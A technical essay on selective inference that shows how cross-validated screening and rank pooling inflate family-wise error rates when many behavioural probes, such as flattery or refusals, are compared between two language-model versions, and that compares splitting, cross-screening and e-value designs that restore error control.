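One defence of the procedure is that it correctly finds clear and stable effects. Cai and colleagues write that it typically finds signals that are stable across the full sample, and in their large simulation the four real effects with the best average ranks were in the top 15 in all ten folds. If 20 behaviours had changed drastically between the two model versions, those 20 probes would fill every place in every round. No null probe would be selected, so testing the 20 on the full data would be harmless.

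Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) confirm this for a simple case in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of methods for testing hypotheses chosen from the data. They simulated a contest between several candidates, picked the one with the highest measurement, and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time with a strong signal, 77.9% with a medium signal, and 0.85% with no signal. Coverage is close to 90% with a strong signal because the winner is nearly certain in advance, so there is hardly any selection to correct for.

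The reply therefore works only if strong effects fill all k places, and the evaluator has to choose k without knowing how many strong effects exist. Suppose five behaviours have changed drastically and k = 20. Their probes fill five places, and the most extreme of the 995 nulls fill the other 15. The expected number of false rejections is 995 × 0.0025, or about 2.49, and the FWER is still about 0.92. The evaluator will usually report a few false findings alongside the five correct ones.

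In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a true value four standard deviations above zero and all the others were at zero. When that candidate ranked first, the ordinary 90% interval contained its true value 93.6% of the time. When a different candidate ranked first, the interval never contained that candidate's true value. Averaged over both cases, coverage was 85.2%, which is close enough to 90% to hide the complete failure in the second case.

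Stability across folds doesn't separate real effects from nulls either, because an excess that arises by chance in the full data is also stable across folds. In their 2018 paper, Cai and colleagues suggest concentrating on the outcomes that come before a large jump in average rank. This works well in their example, where stopping at the second jump leaves nine real effects and no nulls. In the simulation with a million outcomes, the largest jump comes after the seventh outcome, where the average rank goes from 11.5 to 26.9. Stopping there would keep six real effects and one null, outcome 16109, and would lose outcome 9, which is real. The rule can improve a list of leads, but it does not give a known error rate.

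### The same problem in other research

Neufeld and colleagues trace warnings about choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data back at least to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in the 1940s, and say the practice is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) deals with the same problem in small language models. It searches for the layer that best separates true statements from false ones. The best of 29 layers will look good by chance, even when its accuracy comes from held-out data. To measure how good it would look by chance, the researchers shuffled the true and false labels 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search over layers.

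Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, searched for properties of test questions, such as length, that go with a language model's errors. They divided the questions once into a discovery set and a holdout set. To count false reports, they shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. On a benchmark of long documents with 41 candidate properties, their search of the discovery set picked out at least one false pattern in 23.0% of the shuffles. This fell to 8.5% when they also required a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the holdout set. The holdout check was useful because the holdout questions had no influence on which properties were chosen. If they had swapped the two sets, searched again and averaged each property's two differences, the average would have been close to the full-sample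 difference that made the property look interesting.

The method most similar to the 2017 procedure is pre-validation, which tests whether a prediction rule based on gene data adds anything to established clinical predictors. The analyst builds the rule on nine tenths of the patients, predicts the outcomes of the remaining tenth, repeats this for each tenth, and then tests the pooled predictions on all patients. In *A study of pre-validation*, Höfling and Tibshirani (2008) simulated this with 80 patients and 1,000 genes that had no relation to the outcome, choosing the ten most promising genes anew in each of ten rounds. A test at the 5% level rejected the true null hypothesis 12.6% of the time, and a test at the 1% level rejected it 5.3% of the time. The test can also reject too rarely. With 20 patients and five folds, the 5% test rejected only 2.5% of the time.

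This inflation is much milder than 92%, partly because there is only one test. The prediction rule also changes from round to round, so the pooled predictions do not simply reproduce a full-sample result. But more data would not remove the inflation. For a simple version in which the rule is a linear regression on q unrelated features, Höfling and Tibshirani prove that in large samples the test statistic behaves like

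(C − q)/√C,

where C has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The numerator has mean 0 and variance 2q, and for large q the denominator is close to √q. The statistic therefore has a variance of about 2, where the standard test assumes 1, and a one-sided test at 5% rejects about 12% of the time. Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-validation Revisited*, extend the result to gene data that are correlated with the clinical predictors, and again find that the standard normal distribution fits poorly.

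A similar correction appears in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of whether simple classifiers can detect bias in a language model's internal activations. The researchers pooled held-out scores over five folds. When they ran the whole analysis on pure noise features, the pooled scores varied more than the theory for a single held-out sample predicts, so they multiplied the theoretical standard deviation by 1.4. That is close to the √2 implied by Höfling and Tibshirani's formula, though the two settings differ.

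## Pooling the folds by rank changes the hypothesis being tested

The released software pools by rank. For each rank r, it takes the held-out estimate for the probe ranked r-th in each fold and averages these estimates over the folds. Under the global null, each estimate is right on average, which removes the bias of per-probe pooling. But each average describes a mixture of probes, because the r-th probe can differ between folds. The ten estimates in each average are also not independent, although the p-value is calculated as if they were.

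### A quantity that the data define

The theory of such data-defined targets comes from Hubbard, Kherad-Pajouh and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Data Adaptive Target Parameters*. For fold v, an algorithm examines the screening sample and picks a quantity Ψᵥ, for example "the difference between the two versions on the probe that ranked first". The target is the average of the true values of these quantities:

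ψ₀ = (1/V) × Σ Ψᵥ(P₀),

where P₀ is the true distribution of the transcripts. The estimator replaces each true value with the estimate from the corresponding held-out fold and averages those.

If flattery ranks first in six of the ten screening samples and unearned agreement in the other four, the target for rank 1 is 0.6 times the true difference in flattery plus 0.4 times the true difference in unearned agreement. Dividing the same transcripts into different folds would change the weights and therefore the target.

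An average like this can answer a sensible question. Hubbard and colleagues apply the method to 3,142 men in a study of heart disease. In each of ten rounds, an algorithm learns a rule for deciding whose cholesterol to lower, and data from the held-out men are used to estimate how much the rule would reduce heart disease. The ten rules differ slightly, but that doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know how well such rules perform. On average they would lower the risk by 3.1% while treating about 44% of the men. An evaluator could similarly ask whether the probes that screening picks tend to show real differences. But an evaluator who wants to report that the new version flatters users more needs a result about flattery. Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that an average over splits may be harder to interpret than a single parameter.

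### The theorem and the condition that ties break

Their Theorem 1 concerns the estimation error, the gap between the estimator and ψ₀. Multiplied by √n, this error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the analyst can estimate. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Given the screening sample, the held-out estimate must behave like an average of influence-curve values, with a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. A difference between two rates satisfies this.
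- As the data grow, the influence curve of the selected quantity must settle to a fixed limit. The limit may vary from fold to fold, but it may not depend on the data.

The theorem places no limit on how complicated the selection algorithm is. The analyst does not even have to be able to write it down, so a person could explore the screening sample by hand.

The second condition is hard to meet for probes. Flattery and unearned agreement have different influence curves, so the curve for rank 1 stabilises only if the choice of probe also stabilises. Suppose one probe has a true difference of 0.3 and another 0.2, with independent marks and rates of yes near one half. With 45 screening transcripts per version, the weaker probe ranks first about 25% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would take roughly 540 transcripts per version. If the true differences are equal, each probe is equally likely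 to rank first at any sample size.

Under the global null, all 1,000 true differences are zero, so all the probes are tied. The condition fails in the first case that any claim of FWER control must cover. It also fails when only a few behaviours have changed. If five probes have large, distinct effects and k = 20, those five may consistently take ranks 1 to 5, but ranks 6 to 20 go to whichever of the other 995 happen to look best.

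With yes/no marks, many of the ties are exact. Suppose 1,000 independent null probes have yes rates near one half. In a screening sample, about 13 of them will have at least 11 more yeses for the new version than for the old one, and about nine will have exactly 10 more. Only about seven of those nine fit in the top 20, and which ones get in depends on rounding error or the order of the columns in the data.

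Hubbard and colleagues also prove two theorems for analysts who reuse data. Theorem 2 keeps the ten screening samples but estimates each selected quantity on the full data. Theorem 3 uses the full data both to choose a quantity and to estimate it, which they describe as inference for "data-dredging". Both theorems require the influence curve to settle as the sample grows and to belong to a Donsker class, a set of functions small enough for the central limit theorem to hold for all of them at once. Any fixed, finite list of yes/no probes meets the Donsker condition. Theorem 3 still requires the selection to settle, which does not happen when probes are tied.

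One of their simulations resembles the running example. An algorithm ranks genes by their difference between two groups and selects the top 15, and the target is the average difference over those 15. The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value:

| Sample size | Held-out estimates (Theorem 1) | Same splits, estimates on all data (Theorem 2) | No splitting (Theorem 3) |
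|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 91% | 66% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 77% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Holding data out helps a lot at n = 100, the sample size of the running example, but the interval still misses the truth 17% of the time instead of 5%. The simulation also favours the method, because Hubbard and colleagues drew the true effects from a normal distribution, so no two genes were exactly tied and the global null was not tested. It also estimates only one number, the average of 15 genes, whereas the software tests each rank separately.

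The software also departs from their advice on variance. They recommend fitting the influence curve on the screening sample and evaluating it on the held-out fold, which they call important for valid results in finite samples. In *R/adaptest_old.R*, Cai, Hubbard and Hejazi both fit and evaluate it on the held-out fold.

### What a significant rank means

The code averages the estimates at each rank without using the outcomes' names. The version in Bioconductor's check report stores the names separately, in a table showing the share of folds in which each outcome held each rank.

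The package tutorial hosted by Bioconductor shows what such results look like. It uses five folds and k = 35 on 1,000 simulated outcomes. The 35 tests draw on 91 different outcomes, and five ranks are significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

| Rank | Outcomes in the mixture | Adjusted p-value | Likely true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in three folds; 3 and 5 in one each | 0.042 | 0.60 |
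| 2 | 4 and 5 in two folds each; 3 in one | 0.046 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 10 in two folds; 3, 5 and 9 in one each | 0.014 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3 in two folds; 1, 6 and 987 in one each | 0.047 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 1, 4, 257, 519 and 649 in one fold each | 0.042 | 0.24 |

The last column assumes that outcomes 1 to 10 have an effect of 0.6 and the rest have none, as in the simulated trial that Cai and colleagues describe in their 2018 software paper. The data set's documentation, *simulated_array* (2020), does not identify which outcomes have effects, and it gives the number of outcomes as 10,000, whereas the tutorial has 1,000. But the results fit the 2018 design well. All 15 places at ranks 1 to 3 went to outcomes numbered 10 or below, which would be very unlikely if those outcomes were no different from the rest.

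Three of the five outcomes at rank 11 probably have no effect, yet rank 11 has a slightly smaller adjusted p-value than rank 1, where all five outcomes probably have real effects. Rank 4, which is not in the table, was not significant, even though the outcomes in four of its five folds have real effects.

The null hypothesis for rank 11 is that the five effects average zero. If outcomes 1 and 4 have real effects, that hypothesis is false and rejecting it is correct. But the rejection implies at most that at least one of the five outcomes has an effect, so it would be a mistake to take it as evidence about any particular outcome. The tutorial encourages this mistake by describing this part of the output as the names of the biomarkers that are significant after the multiple testing stage. The five significant ranks contain 11 different outcomes, and a user who reported all 11 as discoveries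 would probably be wrong about four of them.

So even a perfect test of each rank would not control the FWER the evaluator wants to control. That rate concerns 1,000 null hypotheses, one for each probe, and per-rank pooling tests none of them. From a rejection at rank 3, the evaluator might learn that something among flattery, refusals and invented citations has changed. If the release decision depends on which one changed, the evaluator would need a further test.

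A mixture is easy to interpret only to the extent that the folds agree, and where they agree by chance, the selection bias returns. If flattery ranks first in all ten folds, the result for rank 1 seems to be only about flattery, but its average is the full-sample difference in flattery, as in per-probe pooling. The evaluator is again testing the probe on the transcripts used to choose it.

Mixing can also hide real changes. If the user sets the ranking function in *generate parameter wrapper* to sort by absolute size, the ranking ignores the sign but the held-out estimates keep it. Suppose flattery has risen by 0.3, refusals have fallen by 0.3, and each ranks first in five of the ten folds. The target for rank 1 is then exactly zero, so the test has no power to detect either change.

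### Why the folds are not independent

The p-value for each rank uses a standard error that sums the variances of the fold estimates and ignores their covariances. This would be correct if the ten estimates were independent. When no probe has changed, each estimate has mean zero given its screening sample, but the estimates may still be dependent because fold 1 helps choose the probe for fold 2 and vice versa.

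The simplest case to calculate is two probes, A and B, with independent marks and no true difference. Let aᵥ and bᵥ be their estimates in fold v, each divided by its standard deviation, and treat them as standard normal. Define

zᵥ = (aᵥ − bᵥ)/√2 and wᵥ = (aᵥ + bᵥ)/√2,

which are also independent and standard normal. The software ranks by signed effect, so in fold v it picks A if the sum of z over the other folds is positive, and B otherwise. Let sᵥ be +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The estimate for rank 1 in fold v is then

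tᵥ = (wᵥ + sᵥzᵥ)/√2.

The variance of the pooled statistic follows in four steps.

1. The sign sᵥ depends only on the other folds, so tᵥ has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Take folds 1 and 2. The w terms are independent of everything else and drop out, which leaves a covariance of ½ E[s₁z₁s₂z₂]. This need not be zero, because s₁ depends on z₂ and s₂ depends on z₁.
3. Let R be the sum of z over the remaining V − 2 folds. Once R is known, the expectation splits into E[z₂ sign(z₂ + R)] × E[z₁ sign(z₁ + R)]. Each factor equals 2φ(R), where φ is the standard normal density. The covariance given R is therefore 2φ(R)², or exp(−R²)/π.
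4. R is normal with variance V − 2, so exp(−R²) averages 1/√(2V − 3). Any two folds therefore have a covariance of 1/(π√(2V − 3)).

The standardised average is the sum of the tᵥ divided by √V. Its variance is

1 + (V − 1)/(π√(2V − 3)),

where the test assumes 1. If the distribution were normal with this variance, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject as follows:

| Folds (V) | Variance | Approximate rate of false rejection |
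|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 9% |
| 5 | 1.48 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.69 | 13% |

More folds make the problem worse, and the number of transcripts does not appear in the formula.

With 1,000 probes the covariance has no such simple form, but it is still positive because of a symmetry between probes. A small increase in probe A's total changes probe B's chance of ranking r-th by as much as the same increase in B's total changes A's chance. For independent probes with normal estimates, this makes the covariance a sum of squares at every rank. The size of the excess will vary with the rank and the number of probes, so the figures for two probes illustrate the effect but don't set an upper limit.

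He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, derive the same kind of variance for tests of whether a treatment helps some people more than others. A model trained on the other folds ranks the people in each fold by predicted benefit, and the test compares the top half with the bottom half. Their variance formula has one free parameter, the correlation between the part of a fold's data that trains the rankings and the part that evaluates them. Setting this correlation to 1/√2 gives the two-probe formula exactly.

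They also prove that the distribution is not normal under any rescaling. With two folds, it is symmetric and has lighter tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. For the two-probe case, their description implies a false rejection rate of about 8.2% at the 5% level, slightly below the 9% in the table. With many folds, the distribution is skewed to the left.

The two-probe example shows where the skew comes from. Suppose A and B finish with equal totals over all ten folds. If A did better than B in fold 3, then B must be ahead over the other nine combined, so the screening sample picks B for fold 3. In every fold, the software therefore picks the probe with the lower held-out estimate, and all ten choices lower the average. With rates near one half, the average is around −0.17, about 1.7 standard errors below zero, although neither probe has changed. If A is well ahead by luck,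 every fold picks A, and the average is A's full-sample difference, which is usually positive. These moderate positive results balance the rarer, larger negative ones. An evaluator who ranks by increase and then finds a significant decrease at a top rank should suspect this artefact.

In He and Yan's main simulation the correlation is 0.80, slightly higher than for two probes. With 6,000 units, the usual 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 9.1% of the time with two folds, 15.2% with ten and 19.3% with fifty. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, found a similar rate with a more flexible learning algorithm. Treating the statistics from five folds as independent produced false rejections in 9.68% of 10,000 simulated trials of 1,000 people each.

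Correcting for 20 ranks does not remove the excess. The Bonferroni threshold for each test is 0.0025, but with two probes and two folds the true rate at that threshold is about 0.0047. If all 20 ranks behaved this way, the bound on the chance of any false rejection would rise from 5% to about 9%. With ten folds, the normal approximation gives about 0.02 per test, or 0.4 expected false rejections across the 20 ranks instead of 0.05. That figure is rough because the approximation is poor so far into the tail, and for two folds it gives nearly twice the true rate. On these figures, per-rank pooling is much less misleading under the global null than per-probe pooling, which has a 92% error rate, but it does not keep the error rate to 5%.

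### Stability

Ties destroy stability, a property central to the theory of cross-validation. A procedure is stable if replacing one observation in the training data hardly changes its results on new data. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) used stability to prove a central limit theorem for cross-validated prediction error. They identify dependence between the fold estimates as the main obstacle to valid confidence intervals, and their theorem shows that this dependence becomes harmless if the procedure is stable enough.

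The theorem requires nγ/σ² to approach zero as n grows. Here γ is the average squared change in the loss on a new data point, measured relative to its mean, when the analyst replaces one training point. σ² is the variance, across data points, of the loss averaged over training samples.

This condition fails when two probes are tied. Replacing one transcript usually leaves their order unchanged, but when it reverses the order, the held-out result comes from a different probe and changes by a large amount. The typical lead of one tied probe over the other grows like √n, so the chance that one transcript reverses their order shrinks only like 1/√n. As a result, nγ grows like √n, when the condition requires it to vanish. In the running example, with rates near one half, two tied probes are within one yes of each other in about 18% of screening samples. He and Yan show that the condition fails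 in their setting for the same reason, and they construct a counterexample to a published central limit theorem for the kind of test they study.

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) organises the wider theory around this property. It simplifies the proofs of the central limit theorems and applies the theorems to several selection problems, including a test of many means. Lei notes that reasonable estimators often satisfy stability conditions. But choosing the largest of many nearly equal effects can be unstable, because a small change in the data can change which effect is chosen.

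A comparison of two procedures can be unstable even when each procedure is stable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied the Lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Cross-validation gave accurate confidence intervals for the error of one Lasso model. For the difference in error between two Lasso models with slightly different settings, the intervals contained the true value far too rarely, even with samples of up to 100,000. As n grows, the two models become nearly identical, so σ² for their difference shrinks towards zero. But γ does not shrink fast enough to offset this, so the ratio nγ/σ² grows at least as fast as √n, as it does for tied probes.

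Comparisons between ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting them to zero, did not show this failure in the simulations. Comparisons using soft-thresholding, a simpler relative of the Lasso, were also stable when every true coefficient was nonzero, but one true coefficient of zero was enough to make them unstable. An evaluator with 1,000 probes should expect hundreds of true differences at or near zero.

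### Repairing the variance

Wager recommends using the folds in sequence. The evaluator would rank the probes on fold 1 and estimate on fold 2, then rank on folds 1 and 2 and estimate on fold 3, and so on. The evaluator never uses a fold to choose a probe for an earlier one, which removes the two-way dependence. In Wager's simulation, the false rejection rate fell from 9.68% to 5.21%. When a real effect was present, the sequential test detected it 65.5% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the invalid test and 21.1% for a valid alternative that takes the median of the five p-values. In the running example, the first ranking would rest on ten transcripts, so the early choices of probe would be almost random.

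He and Yan compare the usual statistic with a simulated distribution instead of the normal distribution. Their method, joint calibration, simulates fold results with the estimated correlations, applies the same selection rule to them and records the resulting statistic. In their main simulation, it rejected true null hypotheses between 4.5% and 5.1% of the time for every number of folds tested. The supporting theorem assumes that the number of quantities used for ranking stays fixed as the data grow, so it gives little assurance with 1,000 probes and 100 transcripts.

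Both methods correct the error rate of a test about a mixture of outcomes. An evaluator who applied either one to rank 11 in the tutorial could trust the p-value more, but still would not know which of the five outcomes had an effect.

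## Split designs that keep family-wise control, and their power

An evaluator who wants a valid claim about flattery rather than a mixture of probes can test each named probe only on transcripts that were not used to choose it. Several designs do this and keep the FWER at or below α, but in the running example they all have less power than a plain Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 probes.

### Why a single split is valid

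Suppose the evaluator randomly splits the 100 transcripts into a screening half and an estimation half, each with 25 transcripts from each version. Let S be the data in the screening half. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix S at any value s. The list of probes that the evaluator chooses after seeing s is then a fixed list, as if the evaluator had written it down before collecting any data.
2. The transcripts are independent, so knowing S does not change the distribution of the estimation half. Every true null hypothesis on the list still has a valid p-value. A Bonferroni correction for the k listed probes, or any other method with strong control, therefore gives P(false rejection | S = s) ≤ α.
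3. The bound holds for every s, so it also holds on average: P(false rejection) = E[P(false rejection | S)] ≤ α.

The proof holds however the evaluator chooses which hypotheses to test, whether by ranking differences, ranking p-values or reading the transcripts for hunches. But the evaluator must fix the list, the value of k, the direction of each test and the test itself before looking at the estimation half. Control is strong because step 2 holds whichever null hypotheses are true. If the p-values are exact, control does not rely on a large sample.

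David Cox analysed data splitting in 1975, as Vovk (2020) recounts in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. Cox considered several groups of measurements, only one of which has a positive mean. The analyst picks the group with the highest mean on one portion of the data and tests it on the rest. Cox compared this with an exact test that uses all the data and allows for having picked the largest mean. With ten groups and an effect four standard errors from zero, an analyst who used 40% of the data to choose a group had a 64% chance of picking the right one and finding it significant at the 1% level, compared with 82% for the exact test. Cox put the overall efficiency of splitting at about 80%.

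The trade-off is similar for the flattery probe. The screening half gives a likely direction, so the estimation half needs only a one-sided test, at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If the old version flatters the user in 5 of its 25 held-out transcripts, the new version must do so in at least 16 of 25 (64%) for Fisher's exact test to reach significance. Testing all 1,000 probes on all the transcripts required 31 of 50 (62%). The milder correction therefore roughly makes up for having fewer transcripts to test on, but the probe must also pass the screen.

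### Cross-screening

A single split never tests anything on the screening half. Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, proposed using each half for both purposes:

1. Split the sample in half at random.
2. Use the first half, in any way at all, to choose hypotheses and test statistics. Test those hypotheses on the second half with a method that keeps the FWER at α/2.
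3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Reject every hypothesis that either half rejects.

In the running example, each half picks 20 probes and a direction for each, and the other half tests them at 0.05/2/20 = 0.00125. To be significant, flattery would have to rise from 5 of 25 to 17 of 25 in at least one half that tests it.

The proof applies the single-split argument twice. Let F₂ be the event of at least one false rejection in the second half. Given the first half, its probability is at most α/2, so P(F₂) ≤ α/2 overall. The same holds for F₁, a false rejection in the first half. Therefore

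P(F₁ or F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α.

F₁ and F₂ may not be independent, even though the halves are, because each event depends on both halves. F₂, for example, depends on the first half through the choice of probes and on the second through the tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the two probabilities, which is valid under any dependence. This loses almost no power, because even if the events were independent, the evaluator could test each half only at 0.0253 instead of 0.025.

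Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a US health survey. They matched 234 adults who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in the past month with 234 who had eaten at most one, and compared 46 biomarkers. Nobody assigned these diets at random, so the matched people may differ in ways the survey did not record. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large such a hidden bias would have to be to explain the result. Γ measures the bias as the largest factor by which two matched people's odds of being the fish eater may differ, so Γ = 1 means that both were equally likely to be the fish eater.

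Each half contained 117 pairs and picked two biomarkers. Both halves picked total mercury and methylmercury in the blood. For total mercury, the adjusted p-values were:

| Hidden bias allowed for (Γ) | Bonferroni, all 46 biomarkers | Cross-screening |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 0.505 | 0.035 |

The 0.015 is the second half's p-value of 0.00383 multiplied by four, to correct for the four tests run across the two halves. Part of the gain came from the choice of test. The statistic chosen using the first half gives little weight to small differences, and it also did better than the standard Wilcoxon test in the second half. At Γ = 1, however, the Bonferroni method found four significant biomarkers, while cross-screening had tested only two and could not report the others.

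Zhao and colleagues conclude that cross-screening is unattractive for randomised studies with few hypotheses but can be attractive for sensitivity analyses with hundreds or thousands. When an analysis allows for more bias than exists, true null hypotheses hardly ever produce small p-values. With 250 pairs, no actual bias and an allowance of Γ = 1.25, a Wilcoxon test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most about 0.07% of the time. The screen can then discard the true nulls at little risk, while the Bonferroni method still corrects for each one. In a simulation with 100 hypotheses, one real effect, 250 pairs and Γ = 2, cross-screening with Wilcoxon's test detected the effect 72.7% of the time and Bonferroni 18.7%. An evaluator who runs both model versions on scenarios of the same kind has no such hidden bias to allow for, and so does not gain this advantage.

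For that simulation, Zhao and colleagues ranked the hypotheses on one half of the data and tested them in that order on the other half, without fixing k. They tested each hypothesis at the full α/2 and stopped at the first one they could not reject. This also controls the FWER, because a false rejection can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the order is rejected. The procedure suits an evaluator who expects the real changes to rank at the top.

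### More than two folds

The same proof works for V folds. For each fold, the evaluator chooses probes using the other V − 1 folds, then tests them on the fold left out, controlling the FWER at α/V. The V error probabilities add up to at most α, even though the screening samples overlap heavily.

With ten folds and 20 probes in each, this is the option without pooling, which has a threshold of 0.00025 per test. It keeps family-wise control but has very little power. If a probe's z over all the transcripts has mean μ, its z in one fold has mean μ/√10. The one-sided threshold is a z of 3.48, so for even odds of rejection in a given fold, μ must be 3.48 × √10, or about 11. For even odds of rejection in at least one of the ten folds, μ must be about 6.3. With the full-sample Bonferroni correction, a μ of 4.06 is enough for even odds.

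Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume a normal test statistic, and Fisher's exact test can't reach this threshold with ten transcripts. With ten folds, the screening samples are ample, but the estimation samples are far too small.

### Combining many random splits

Cox's more basic objection to splitting was that two analysts can apply the same method to the same data and get different answers. Vovk simulated ten data sets from Cox's setting and split each one 100 times. When the effect was moderate, whether a data set gave a significant result depended strongly on the split. An evaluator could exploit this by splitting the data again until a favoured probe passes.

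Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this a "p-value lottery" and propose combining many splits. In its simplest form, and in terms of probes, their method works as follows:

1. Split the transcripts in half at random B times. Their simulations use B = 50.
2. In each split, screen on one half and compute p-values on the other for the 20 chosen probes. Multiply these by 20, and give every other probe a p-value of 1.
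3. For each probe, take the median of its B adjusted p-values and double it.
4. Reject if the result is at most α.

Doubling the median pays for the unknown dependence between splits. The doubled median is at most α only if at least half of the splits give an adjusted p-value of at most α/2. Let πⱼ be the share of splits that do so for probe j. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so P(πⱼ ≥ ½) ≤ 2E[πⱼ]. In any one split, at most k true null hypotheses survive the screen, and each has at most an α/(2k) chance of an adjusted p-value that small. The sum of E[πⱼ] over the true null hypotheses is therefore at most α/2, and

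FWER ≤ 2 × α/2 = α.

Meinshausen and colleagues prefer a version that searches for the best quantile between 5% and 100% instead of always using the median. To correct for the search, it multiplies the p-value by 1 − ln 0.05, about 4. In their simulations, the single split's family-wise error rate often exceeded the 5% target, while the combined method's did so in only a few settings. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 50 runs. On real data on 287 DNA segments and 195 candidate protein-binding patterns, the combined method found one significant pattern and the single split found none.

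The guarantee in that paper is weaker than the proof above suggests, because it concerns regression. The paper builds on the "screen and clean" method from *High-dimensional variable selection* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2007), which fits a series of candidate models on one third of the data, picks one by its prediction error on the second third, and tests the surviving variables on the last third. A regression coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model, so if the screen drops a relevant variable, an irrelevant one correlated with it can look significant even on fresh data. In a simulation that Wasserman and Roeder designed to cause this problem, the false positive rate was between 14% and 49%. Their theorem therefore requires the screen to keep every relevant variable with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

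An evaluator who tests one probe at a time does not need this condition, because whether flattery has changed does not depend on which other probes the screen kept. If the screen drops a probe that has changed, the procedure loses power, but this cannot cause a false rejection.

Wasserman and Roeder also analysed the case where the analyst picks the model and tests its variables on the same part of the data. They found a threshold that restores control but called it "hopelessly large". With 100 observations in that part, 1,000 variables and models of up to 20 variables, their formula gives a threshold of about 530 standard errors. For separate probes, a threshold of only 4.06 standard errors covers any choice among 1,000 of them.

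**What many splits amount to.** As the number of splits grows, the luck of the split averages out and the doubled median depends almost entirely on the full data. Let Z be a probe's z over all 100 transcripts. A random split divides it into

estimation z = (Z + D)/√2 and screening z = (Z − D)/√2,

where D is approximately standard normal and reflects only the split. The probe counts as a success in a given split if its screening z is above 2.33, which puts it in the top 20, and its estimation z is above 3.02, the one-sided threshold for 0.00125. For this to happen in at least half of the splits, Z must be at least about 4.54.

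The full Bonferroni correction requires a z-statistic of only 4.06, so an evaluator who runs thousands of splits to get a reproducible answer will find fewer changes than one who tests all 1,000 probes once without splitting.

**Using the order of the splits.** Newer rules recover some of this power. P-values from repeated random splits are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order. In *Combining exchangeable p-values*, Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024) recompute twice the median or twice the average after each new split and keep the smallest value so far. This is valid because a stronger form of Markov's inequality bounds the chance that any of the running averages gets too high. The analyst can also stop after any number of splits. As before, adding the bounds over the true null hypotheses bounds the FWER.

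Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, show that a rule for combining p-values can benefit from their exchangeability only if it uses their order. An analyst who takes the smallest p-value from K splits must multiply it by K even if the p-values are exchangeable, according to *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026).

The extra power makes the result less reproducible. Suppose that, given the transcripts, each new split is a success for a certain probe with probability s, where s is below one half. The share of successes will settle at s, so the ordinary doubled median will not reject. But the running share behaves like a random walk, and the chance that it is ever at least one half is 2s. If s is 0.2, one evaluator in five rejects at the first split, another one in five rejects later, and the other three never do. All five have the same transcripts, so the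 result again depends on the random splits, though to a lesser degree.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, give an algorithm that adds splits until the remaining variation due to splitting falls below a chosen limit. They prove that tests based on p-values or e-values stay valid under this stopping rule.

Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, estimate how the combined statistic behaves under the null hypothesis, which avoids a worst-case factor such as 2. Gasparin and colleagues expect this method to be more powerful when its assumptions hold, but its guarantee applies only in large samples. The method repeats the whole analysis on subsamples of n/ln n observations. With 100 transcripts, each subsample would contain 21, which the evaluator would have to split again into a screening part and an estimation part.

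An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1/α under the null is at most α, so an e-value of 20 or more is significant at the 5% level. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. Vovk therefore suggests averaging the e-values from different splits, which requires no extra factor of 2.

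Averaging e-values is a valid way to pool a named probe's results over folds. In each round, the evaluator computes e-values on the estimation sample for the 20 chosen probes and assigns 0 to the rest. The evaluator then averages each probe's ten values and rejects if the average is at least k/α = 400. In any one round, the expected e-values of the true null hypotheses add up to at most 20, so the same is true of the averages. Markov's inequality then gives an FWER of at most 20/400 = 5%. This achieves the correction for 20 tests that the 2017 procedure was meant to provide, and it holds even when the ten values are dependent.

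But the threshold of 400 is hard to reach even in the best case, where the evaluator knows the effect size and uses the likelihood ratio, exp(δz − δ²/2), as the e-value. Here δ is the mean of z in the estimation sample. For a probe with a full-sample mean z of 4.06, a typical half-split gives an e-value of about 62, and a typical fold of ten transcripts gives about 2.3.

### Power against testing every probe

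To compare the designs, suppose one probe has changed and the other 999 have not. The changed probe's full-sample z is normal with mean 4.06 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator ranks the probes by absolute z, keeps the top 20 and runs a one-sided test on each in the direction seen in the screen.

- **Full-sample Bonferroni.** The two-sided threshold for 0.00005 is a z of 4.06, so the power is 0.50.
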